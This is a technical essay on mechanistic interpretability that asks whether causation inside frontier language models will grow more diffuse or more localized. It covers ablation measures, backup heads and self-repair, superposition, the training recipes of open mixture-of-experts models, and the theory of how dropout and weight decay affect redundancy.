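# Whether causation in frontier models will grow more diffuse or more localized

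## What it means for causation in a model to be diffuse or localized

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain those scores by finding the internal parts of the model that produce them. Causation is *localized* when a few parts account for most of the effect on an output, and *diffuse* when many parts each contribute a little and no small set accounts for most of the effect. The difference matters to people who audit models by tracing the internal causes of a risky behaviour, because a few parts are much easier to find and disable than thousands.

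Whether causation in future models will be more diffuse or more localized is an open question. To assess it, we need to define some terms and decide exactly what to count.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Two kinds of parts do the adding:

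- *Attention heads* copy information from one token's stream to another's. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up.
- *Feed-forward neurons* work on one token at a time. Each computes a single number and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to it. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward networks (the *experts*) replace the single large one in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

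A *component*, from here on, is any part of the network that one can intervene on: a weight, neuron, head, expert or whole layer.

Because the components' outputs are added together, a token's final score is roughly a sum with one term per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call each term the component's *direct effect*. A component also affects the score indirectly, by changing what later components compute. These indirect effects cause most of the difficulties discussed below.

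### Taking parts out and measuring the damage

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with something uninformative (zero, its average, or its value on another input) and seeing what changes. *Activation patching* is a more targeted version that uses two nearly identical inputs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which takes "is", and "The managers", which takes "are". The experimenter copies one component's activation from the plural run into the singular run and measures how far the model's output shifts towards "are".

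The choice of replacement value can affect the answer. Mueller considers zero generally unprincipled, except for units that are zero by default. Averages have problems too. If two neurons' joint activity always lies on a circle, their average is the centre, a state the network never enters.

Later sections rely on three measures of concentration. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses two of them: the drop in performance from ablating the most important head, and the number of heads one has to ablate, greedily, to cause 80% damage. A large drop or a small number of heads means the cause is concentrated.

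The third is the size of the *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. To say how big a circuit is, one needs a standard for when it is good enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this one:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the whole model's score on the task, m(C) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) is the score after ablating everything. *Completeness* is the same fraction computed with the circuit ablated and the rest left intact. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Circuit size is the smallest number of components that reaches a fixed faithfulness threshold, which is 0.85 in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026).

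Induction, the ability to continue "A B … A" with "B", is more localized in some models than in others. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating two attention heads eliminated it in OLMo 1B. OLMoE 1B-7B, a related mixture-of-experts model, used four heads for it, and in Pythia 1B performance stopped falling only after eleven heads were ablated.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever the total score for it is above 2.75. Here are three models that all reach 5.0.

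**(a)** Ten components contribute 0.5 each. Removing any one lowers the score to 4.5 and doesn't change the answer. The answer first flips at the fifth removal, when the score falls from 3.0 to 2.5.

**(b)** One component contributes 4.0 and two others contribute 0.5 each. Removing the big one leaves 1.0, so a single removal flips the answer.

**(c)** This case is the same as (b), except that a fourth component contributes nothing while the big one is working and 3.0 when the big one is removed. After the removal, the total is 4.0, and the answer does not change.

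| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop from removing the top component | 0.5 (10%) | 4.0 (80%) | 1.0 (20%) |
| Removals needed to flip the answer | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Removals needed for 80% damage | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit size at faithfulness 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Score left after removing that circuit | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Someone who only ran single ablations would see small drops in both (a) and (c), and might call both diffuse. That would be wrong for (c), because one component supplies four fifths of the score in the intact model, exactly as in (b). Circuit size correctly reflects this, and the last row of the table shows that something else takes over when that component is ablated.

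Some real networks show this pattern, in which a small circuit suffices but removing it does little harm. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the target token's probability at least fivefold for only eleven. The pattern isn't universal. *Where Animacy Lives* removed the circuit from each of four models, reran the same search on what remained, and found almost nothing. The paper notes that this rules out a compact backup that its method can find, but not a large, scattered one.

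Faithfulness also misses components outside the circuit that push against the answer, because it tests the circuit with everything else removed at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, faithfulness sometimes exceeds 1 because the excluded neurons were, on balance, suppressing the right token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), where the components are pieces of weight matrices, uses a stricter condition. The output has to stay the same whichever components outside the circuit are removed, fully or partially, even when an optimizer picks the partial removals to make the test fail.

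### Distribution, redundancy and backup

The example makes it possible to separate three properties that discussions of "distributed" computation often run together.

*Distribution* is how many components contribute to a computation. A component is *redundant* if the others can carry out the computation without it. A *backup* is a component that contributes little or nothing until another one fails.

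Each of these can occur without the others. If the ten components in (a) gave 0.28 each, the total would be 2.80, and removing any one of them would flip the answer. The work would be as widely distributed as before, but with no redundancy. If instead two components gave 4.0 each, the cause would be in just two places, yet removing either one would not change the answer. This output and the original one in (a) are *overdetermined*, meaning that the causes present are more than enough to produce the output, so removing any one of them leaves it unchanged.

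Overdetermination is a well-known problem for the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Ablating one component at a time applies this test to a network. In (a), no component passes, so by this test the answer has no cause.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same puzzle with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, and they remark that people would naturally call the cause "diffuse". They assign each vote a degree of responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the number of other votes that would have to change before it became decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/6, since five others would have to switch first, while each winning voter in a 6–5 election gets 1. By the same rule, each component in (a) gets 1/5, and each of the ten components at 0.28 gets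 1.

So the degree of responsibility measures slack. We can infer little from it about distribution, and it doesn't measure how much something contributes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. Their degrees of responsibility are 1 and 1/2, which aren't proportional to their votes.

The but-for test fails in case (c) for a different reason, which philosophers call *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis substantially revised his 1973 theory, the best-known account of causation as counterfactual dependence, in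 response to doubts about such cases.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts a more recent definition from Joseph Halpern, which lets the tester hold other facts at their actual values while removing the candidate cause. In (c), the tester can hold the backup at zero, its actual value, and remove the big component. The score then drops to 1.0, so the component counts as a cause under this definition.

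Researchers can remove parts of a neural network and measure the effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test in which the small model GPT-2 has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the output that favors "Mary". Removing all three changes the margin between "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. When the researchers removed the three heads and also froze the backups that their method had identified, the margin fell sharply.

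They also prove that a perfectly silent backup and a component that does nothing can have identical values on every metric computed component by component in the intact model. To tell them apart, an auditor has to remove the main component and then measure again. Rushing and Nanda call the backup's compensation for this removal *self-repair* and measure it as the change in the score minus the change in the removed component's direct effect. In (c), self-repair is −1.0 − (−4.0) = 3.0, which is the backup's contribution.

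Overdetermination may not often hide a cause completely. Mueller points out that effects in neural networks are commonly additive, so each component measurably changes the score even when the answer stays the same. In (a), an experimenter who records scores will see ten drops of 0.5. A cause disappears from the scores only if something downstream saturates, so that one input drives it about as hard as two, and as of 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually discard components whose effect falls below a threshold, so they would keep the ten components in (a) but probably discard a thousand components that each lowered the score by 0.005.

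### The answer depends on the level of description

So far "component" has meant whatever the example needed. In practice the choice of unit can reverse the verdict.

Suppose a model represents whether a text is in French and uses this to choose its next word. Such a property is called a *feature*, and there is a lot of evidence that networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations. One direction can involve thousands of neurons. Removing the direction stops the model from representing the language, but ablating any single neuron has no noticeable effect. The cause is therefore localized among features and diffuse among neurons.

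*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of diffuse causation. Ablating one unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information), because training had spread the feature over many carriers. The paper recommends ablating directions, since counting units understates how much a feature matters.

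Arora and colleagues found that the size of a circuit depends even more on the choice of units within a single block. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, describing the same feed-forward blocks first by the coordinates of their output vectors and then by the activations of their neurons one step earlier. The circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the circuits of output coordinates. With a better attribution method, around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, which is about as compact as circuits built from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors computations that line up with individual neurons,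 while the output coordinates are arbitrary axes.

The choice of unit also affects how much of a circuit stays constant between inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once with heads and whole feed-forward blocks as units and once with single neurons. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit with the coarse units, but 3.9% with neurons. With the coarse units, however, ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own, so the same blocks can recur across a task's examples while being hardly specific to that task.

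The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution technique. When Li and Subramani applied two techniques to the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The circuits that one of those techniques produced for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56). A comparison between models is therefore only worth much if it uses the same technique for each.

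Differences in architecture can change the unit being ablated. Many recent models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of the vectors they copy information from. Venkatesh reports that damaging induction by 80% takes 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B, which has ordinary heads, and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses grouped-query attention. But each layer of the Qwen model has twelve heads sharing two sets of vectors, so ablating one set disrupts six heads at once. This may explain some of the gap.

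### One feature in many neurons, many features in one neuron

People also use "distributed" to mean that one feature is spread across several neurons, or that one neuron helps represent several features, and these two properties have different consequences. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives an example of both in a small network that represents coloured shapes. The network represents "green" by neurons A and B firing together and "square" by D and E firing together, and A also helps represent other colours.

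Features share neurons because of *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because each active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but this does little harm if features seldom occur together.

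Someone trying to stop a behaviour by removing neurons has to remove more of them if the feature behind it is spread over many neurons, and each removal does more unintended damage if those neurons also carry other features. A feature can be spread out without any superposition, as it would be if ten neurons all detected French and nothing else. A model could also have a great deal of superposition while each of its outputs depended on only two or three features. So evidence that large models have more superposition is not by itself evidence that causation among their features is becoming more diffuse.

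### The forecast

The question is whether the number of removals and the circuit size will go up or down as developers build new frontier models (the most capable of their time). Evidence could settle this if the behaviour, the kind of component and the way of ablating it stay the same across models.

The main trend people cite for causation growing more diffuse is increasing model size. According to Venkatesh, the field's standard assumption is that larger models hold more redundant representations and spread computation over more components. More training may also make causation more diffuse. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroys a capability grew from one or two in small models and early checkpoints to three in large models and late checkpoints.

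Whether causation grows more diffuse with scale can depend on whether we measure the number of heads involved or their share of the total. Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, Venkatesh's count for induction rises from 22 heads to 28, but the share falls from 5.7% to 2.7% because the smaller model has 384 heads and the larger has 1,024. The count is probably more useful to an auditor who has to understand each head in the circuit. The share is more informative about how the network is organized.

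Causation may grow more localized if developers train without dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training and so penalizes a network for relying on any one unit. Developers who train for a single epoch (one pass over the data) have less overfitting to prevent and can skip dropout, which removes one reason for the network to duplicate its computations. Sparse expert routing also favors localization, at least among experts, since only a few of them handle each token. Venkatesh adds grouped-query attention to these reasons and argues that large deployed models may be easier to trace than most researchers assume.

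Distillation (training one model to match another's outputs) and quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits) could make causation more localized or more diffuse. A smaller or coarser copy has less capacity for duplicate mechanisms, which could make causation more localized. But rounding errors do the most harm where a model depends on a few extreme values, so training that accounts for those errors might make causation more diffuse.

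## How frontier models are trained and built in 2026

All of these predictions depend on developers omitting dropout, adding experts and so on, which outsiders can't check for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores and safety evaluations for their leading models, but not how they build and train them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted even the model's size.

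The evidence has to come from companies that release their models' weights. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), disclose the most detail. Their models are just behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the company's strongest model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed laboratories probably make many of the same choices because they face the same hardware and serving costs, though this is a guess.

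### Dropout went away years ago

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used a dropout rate of 0.1 (10% of certain activations switched off at each training step) for its base model and 0.3 for a larger one. BERT (2018), T5 (2019) and the standard implementation of GPT-2 (2019) also used 0.1. BERT made about 40 passes over its training text, so it had many chances to memorize it.

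Google later released a version of T5 pre-trained without dropout, noting that this improved quality, and also pre-trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM (2022) without it. Meta still used a dropout rate of 0.1 for OPT-175B that year. Since then, most developers have stopped mentioning dropout. *DeepSeek-V4* lists optimizer settings down to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero but gives no dropout rate, which suggests the rate was zero. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) imitated the disclosed recipes in small models and also used no dropout.

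The trend away from dropout is real, although the evidence for it in recent models is mostly that their published descriptions don't mention dropout. The trend is also old, so if ending dropout made causation more localized, most of that shift has already happened, and we shouldn't expect another one from the next generation. The change does affect how we read older evidence, because GPT-2, where eight backup heads compensated for three ablated ones, was very likely trained with dropout.

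*Weight decay*, an older regularizer still in use, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Developers introduced it to prevent overfitting, but Apte argues that its main benefits now are stable training and a lower final loss. The three open recipes that Apte compares all set its coefficient to 0.1.

### Four open models compared

The table below covers two generations of models from each company. The older models' parameter counts come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and the remaining details for V3 come from DeepSeek's 2024 technical report. Most of the K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of the K3 technical report, gives the width and depth of K2.

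| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Kimi K2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 671B | 1.04T | 1.6T | 2.8T |
| Active parameters per token | 37B | 32.6B | 49B | 104B |
| Hidden dimension | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts selected per token | 8 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
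| Training tokens | 14.8T | 15.5T | 33T | not in the model card |
| Optimizer | AdamW | MuonClip | Muon | Per-Head Muon |
| Number format | FP8 training | FP8 released weights | FP4 experts, mostly FP8 otherwise | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |

The hidden dimension, the length of the vector that each layer reads, is 7,168 in all four models, while the total number of parameters has quadrupled. Almost all of the growth is in the experts. Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three 7,168 by 3,072 matrices, or about 66 million parameters. Each of the 61 layers has 384 experts, and together they hold 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters.

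Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek increased both the number of experts per layer and the number of neurons in each expert (from 2,048 to 3,072) by a factor of 1.5. Kimi's experts, by contrast, became smaller as their number grew. K3 has roughly 82,000 experts in total, up from 23,000 in K2, partly because it has more layers. Each has about 33 million parameters, down from 44 million, because K3 compresses each token's vector to 3,584 numbers before passing it to the routed experts.

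Routing is also getting sparser in some model families, but not all. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a trend for total expert parameters to grow faster than active ones, and cites DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek's share of active parameters fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, but Kimi's rose from 3.1% to 3.7% because K3 uses more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

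For an auditor, the number of experts that process a token may matter more than the share of experts that do. Multiplying the experts selected per layer by the number of layers that have experts gives 464 for V3 and 366 for V4-Pro, a drop of about a fifth. The same calculation gives 480 for K2 and 1,472 for K3, so the number roughly tripled even though sparse routing kept the fraction in use small. These counts exclude the one or two *shared experts* per layer, which process every token.

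Other recent open models look broadly similar. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 with about 2.4 trillion parameters, less than 3% of them active, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 1.02 trillion, 42 billion of them active. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which provides rare evidence of how that company builds models, selects 4 of 128 experts.

However, models can improve without getting bigger. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its base model performs on par with V4-Pro's while activating far fewer parameters, partly because DeepSeek selected its training data better. A forecast that assumes models will grow indefinitely should account for this.

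The optimizer has also changed. AdamW, the former standard, rescales the update to each weight separately. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction present in the gradient. K2, V4-Pro and K3 all use versions of Muon. It might leave fewer dominant directions in the weights, which would be a reason to expect more diffuse causation even in models of the same size.

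### The residual stream is no longer a plain sum

The constant hidden dimension hides one way in which DeepSeek's models have widened. V4 carries four parallel copies of the residual stream, so each token has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers running through the network. Each layer still reads a single vector of 7,168. *DeepSeek-V4* writes the update as

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

where X holds the four copies and F is the layer. The weights in A blend the four copies into one input, C determines how much of the layer's output goes to each copy, and B mixes the copies with one another. The entries of B are never negative, and its rows and columns each sum to 1, so the mixing averages the copies and can't amplify them. DeepSeek added this constraint because an earlier version without it often became unstable in deep networks.

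All three sets of mixing weights depend on the input. This makes a component's direct effect harder to define than in an ordinary transformer, where it is one term in a sum. In V4, a head's output passes through every later mixing step before reaching the final score, and ablating the head can also change how those steps mix everything else. An experimenter could prevent that change by freezing the mixing weights at their values from the intact run, but would then be studying a slightly different network.

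K3 departs further from the plain sum. According to Neurohive, its layers take a weighted average of what earlier parts of the network produced, with weights that the model computes as it runs. To save memory, K3 first adds up the outputs within each block of 12 layers and then applies the weights to the block totals. The weights sum to 1, so if an ablation lowers the weight on one block, the combined weight on the others has to rise. That could look like self-repair even if no component has learned to act as a backup.

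### Training with 4-bit weights

Quantization used to be something that people did to a finished model. DeepSeek and Moonshot now do it during training, so that the model can adjust to the rounding. This is *quantization-aware training*. DeepSeek applies it to the expert weights, and to part of the mechanism that selects which earlier text to attend to. For the expert weights it works as follows:

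1. The optimizer keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of every weight.
2. Before each forward pass, the software rounds the weights to a 4-bit format, FP4. This format has only 15 distinct values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6), and each block of 32 weights shares a scale that stretches or shrinks them.
3. The software converts the rounded weights to 8 bits, which loses nothing further, and the model computes with those.
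4. The training software calculates the gradient for the rounded weights and applies it to the master copy, as if no rounding had taken place.

For example, suppose a master weight is 0.04 and its block has a scale of 1/64. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 2.56, which rounds to 3, so the model computes with 3/64, or about 0.047. If training then lowers the master weight to 0.039, the scaled value becomes 2.496, which rounds to 2, and the model computes with about 0.031. Many small updates to the master weight can therefore leave the rounded weight unchanged before another one changes it by a third.

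DeepSeek uses the real 4-bit weights when the model generates text during reinforcement learning, so that the model behaves in training as it will for users. Auditors should also examine the 4-bit version, since that is the one people use.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both introduce 4-bit training only after pre-training, with Moonshot starting at supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example conversations. By then the model has trained on trillions of tokens at higher precision and has presumably formed most of its circuits. Rounding can modify those circuits, but it has little chance to affect how they first form.

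A less noticed change limits how large any one neuron's activation can get. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. In these layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. DeepSeek clamps the first to between −10 and 10 and caps the second at 10, so the product can't be much larger than 100. According to Neurohive, K3 uses a different function that levels off at the same ceiling. These limits prevent the most extreme form of localized causation, in which one huge activation dominates a layer, but a neuron can still have a large effect through large output weights.

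### Merging specialists into one model

Distillation has also changed. The familiar kind trains a small model to match a large one. In V4 and K3, the developers use it to combine several specialists into a single model of full size, with a method called *on-policy distillation*. In DeepSeek's version:

1. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each one goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.
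2. The final model, the *student*, writes its own answer to a prompt.
3. The specialists act as teachers. At each position in the student's answer, they give their own probabilities for every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to those of the teachers, giving most influence to the specialist in the relevant domain.

"On-policy" refers to the second step: the student learns from text that it wrote itself, including its mistakes, instead of from a teacher's polished answers. The quantity it minimizes is a weighted sum over the teachers,

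L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Moonshot estimates the same thing more cheaply. It looks only at the token that the student actually wrote and gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability over the student's, within limits. In the example, the reward is +0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, which averages to −0.51.

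DeepSeek uses more than ten teachers, and this step entirely replaces an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Moonshot uses nine, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort.

This weakens the argument that distillation leaves less room for duplicate mechanisms, because the student here is as large as its teachers and so has as much room for them. The training signal also compares only output probabilities, which two models can match while computing them differently. An audit of the mathematics specialist would therefore not automatically apply to the merged model.

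### How much data the models get

For models that activate only some of their parameters, people usually divide training tokens by active parameters. Apte gives ratios of about 480 for K2, 650 for V4-Pro and 700 for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The V4-Pro figure assumes 32 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek reports 33 trillion, which gives about 670. The table adds three more models and the ratio of tokens to total parameters.

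| | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8T | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5T | 480 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33T | 670 | 21 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22T | 690 | 62 |
| GLM-5 | 28.5T | 710 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32T | 2,460 | 113 |

A 2022 rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends training a dense model on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best results from a fixed training budget. Apte gives two reasons for using far more. First, adding experts shifts the best balance towards fewer active parameters and more data. Second, a developer pays for training once but for the active parameters every time someone uses the model, so it makes sense to train a model with fewer of them for longer. The second reason probably explains much of V4-Flash's ratio, since DeepSeek trained it on nearly as much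 data as V4-Pro, although it has about a quarter as many active parameters.

The two largest models in the table, V4-Pro and K2, were trained on only 21 and 15 tokens per total parameter (last column). The active count seems right for judging how much the parameters used on each token have to do. The total may be a better guide to how much room a model has to store the same thing twice, and by that measure the largest models have no less room than before.

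Developers also keep training models after the first run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model made by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, which brings the total to roughly 950 tokens per active parameter.

### Whether the recipe will last

Developers could stop using dropout because they had so much text that a model seldom saw the same passage twice. Text may not stay that plentiful. *Kimi K2* (2025) already describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited, and about a year later V4-Pro used twice as many tokens as K2.

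Frontier developers have disclosed little about how often they repeat data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of "more than 32T tokens" and a training run of 33 trillion tokens, which suggests about one pass over the corpus. But a developer can include its best sources several times when it assembles the corpus, and the totals would look the same.

*Kimi K2* reports an experiment in which Moonshot compared repeating encyclopedia text with rewriting it. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a model trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9% correctly. Moonshot therefore used rewording for K2, though with only a few versions of each text. The term "single-epoch" can be misleading because K2 was trained on many of the facts repeatedly, even if it was trained on a particular sentence only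 once.

Repeating training data verbatim a few times is fairly harmless. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the data were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, after which the benefit faded. A developer could therefore quadruple its token count without changing much else in its training recipe.

Beyond that, regularization becomes useful again. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), asked how best to train when data is fixed and computation is unlimited. With the usual settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually made the models worse. Tuning the regularization fixed this, and the best weight decay was about 30 times the standard value. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) studied models that train by filling in masked text and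 benefit unusually well from repeated data. It attributed most of the advantage to the random masking of input tokens, and got similar gains from weight decay and from dropout in the feed-forward layers.

These methods would not all affect causation in the same way. Dropout in the feed-forward layers penalizes reliance on any one neuron. Masking hides parts of the text, so it mainly teaches a model to use several clues in its input, but one small circuit could still process all of them. Kim, Kotha and colleagues also worked far below frontier scale, with about 200 million tokens, while V4-Pro used 165,000 times as many.

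Dropout could also return as a way to save computation. *Layer dropout* skips whole layers at random during training, and a skipped layer uses almost no computation, so the method might appeal even to a developer with plenty of fresh text. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, has studied it in more than 2,400 training runs, with models from 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Because the model has to work with layers missing, this training rewards redundancy between layers almost directly.

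Some developers are making weight decay gentler. With a constant coefficient λ and learning rate η, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Apte instead uses 1 − η²λ/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run, so the decay fades faster toward the end of training. The largest model, with 932 million parameters, reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps, and its weights kept their size instead of shrinking by around 60% from their peak. Apte notes that Thinking Machines Lab used a similar rule for Inkling, a frontier-scale model. As long as developers have fresh or reworded text, gentler decay seems likelier than a thirtyfold increase in weight decay. A developer that had to make dozens of passes over the same data would have good reason to strengthen it instead.

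## What theory predicts about width, weight decay and spare capacity

Dropout, weight decay and width each change how much a network is penalized for computing the same thing in several places, and for small networks one can calculate this penalty. Dropout favors this duplication, while weight decay makes little difference to it in the simplest case. The effect of width depends on whether the network still has useful things to learn.

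### Dropout favors copies

Suppose an output y is the sum of k equal contributions from different neurons. Dropout sets each contribution to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p), so that the average output stays the same. Each contribution therefore has a variance of (y/k)² · p/(1 − p). The neurons drop out independently, so the variances add up to

Var(y) = p/(1 − p) · y²/k

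With p = 0.1 and y = 1, the variance is 0.111 for one copy and 0.011 for ten. If training minimizes squared error, the expected loss is the ordinary loss plus this variance, so ten copies have a lower expected loss than one even though they compute nothing new.

When the contributions are unequal, the sum of their squares replaces y²/k. In the worked example from the first section, ten components that add 0.5 each give a variance of 0.28. One component that adds 4.0 and two that add 0.5 each give the same total but a variance of 1.83.

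In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived a penalty of this kind for a family of simple models. It is exact for linear regression. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of a yes-or-no outcome, the penalty is roughly the variance times ½q(1 − q). That factor is close to zero when the model is confident, but Wager and colleagues found that the formula tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions. Such predictions can therefore gain more from copies than the formula implies, and its error is enormous when there is only one copy. For example, a model may be 99.99% sure of the right token out of two because one component adds 9.2 to its score. Dropping that component, which happens one time in ten, makes the two tokens equally likely and gives a loss of 0.69, so the average loss is about 0.07. If ten components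 add 0.92 each instead, the average loss is about 0.0002.

The penalty also depends on how often a feature occurs, since dropping a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing. A network therefore gains more by duplicating a common feature than a rare one. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On examples where a useful feature was present, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary squared-weight penalty.

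A backup component can also protect against dropout, if it outputs nothing until the first component drops out and then supplies the whole contribution. The contribution is then lost only when both drop out, which has probability p². After rescaling, the variance is p²/(1 − p²), or 0.0101 at p = 0.1, so the two components have slightly lower variance than ten additive copies. However, the backup has to come later in the network and detect that the first component is missing. Dropout can therefore favor self-repair as well as distribution.

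In the standard implementation of GPT-2, dropout removes individual coordinates of what a block writes to the residual stream and individual links from an attention head to an earlier token, but not feed-forward neurons. A neuron whose output covers hundreds of coordinates loses only about a tenth of them at a time, so a second copy of it adds little protection. A head that copies "Mary" from a single earlier token loses its whole contribution whenever that link drops out. So the calculation gives a reason for GPT-2 to have backup heads, but much less reason for it to have backup neurons.

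Depth increases the pressure toward redundancy. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats dropout as noise in a communication channel. If a network stores information with no redundancy and each dropout layer erases a fraction D of it, then a fraction (1 − D)^N survives after N layers. At D = 0.1 and N = 12, that is 28%. A redundant code can correct the errors at each layer, so the amount of information passed on stays the same. A transformer should lose less than this formula implies, because the residual stream carries information past each block.

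### Weight decay is close to neutral

Weight decay also seems to favor copies when the penalty counts only outgoing weights. A neuron that passes on a feature through one outgoing weight w incurs a penalty of w². If k neurons carry the same feature through weights of w/k, the total penalty falls to k(w/k)² = w²/k.

This leaves out the weights that the copies need to compute the feature. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its output. Its contribution is therefore proportional to uv, where u is the length of its incoming weight vector and v is its outgoing weight. A neuron that contributes w = uv adds u² + v² to the weight decay penalty, which is at least 2|w| and equals 2|w| when u and v are the same size. Each of k copies has to contribute w/k and adds at least 2|w|/k,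 so the smallest possible total is 2|w| for any k.

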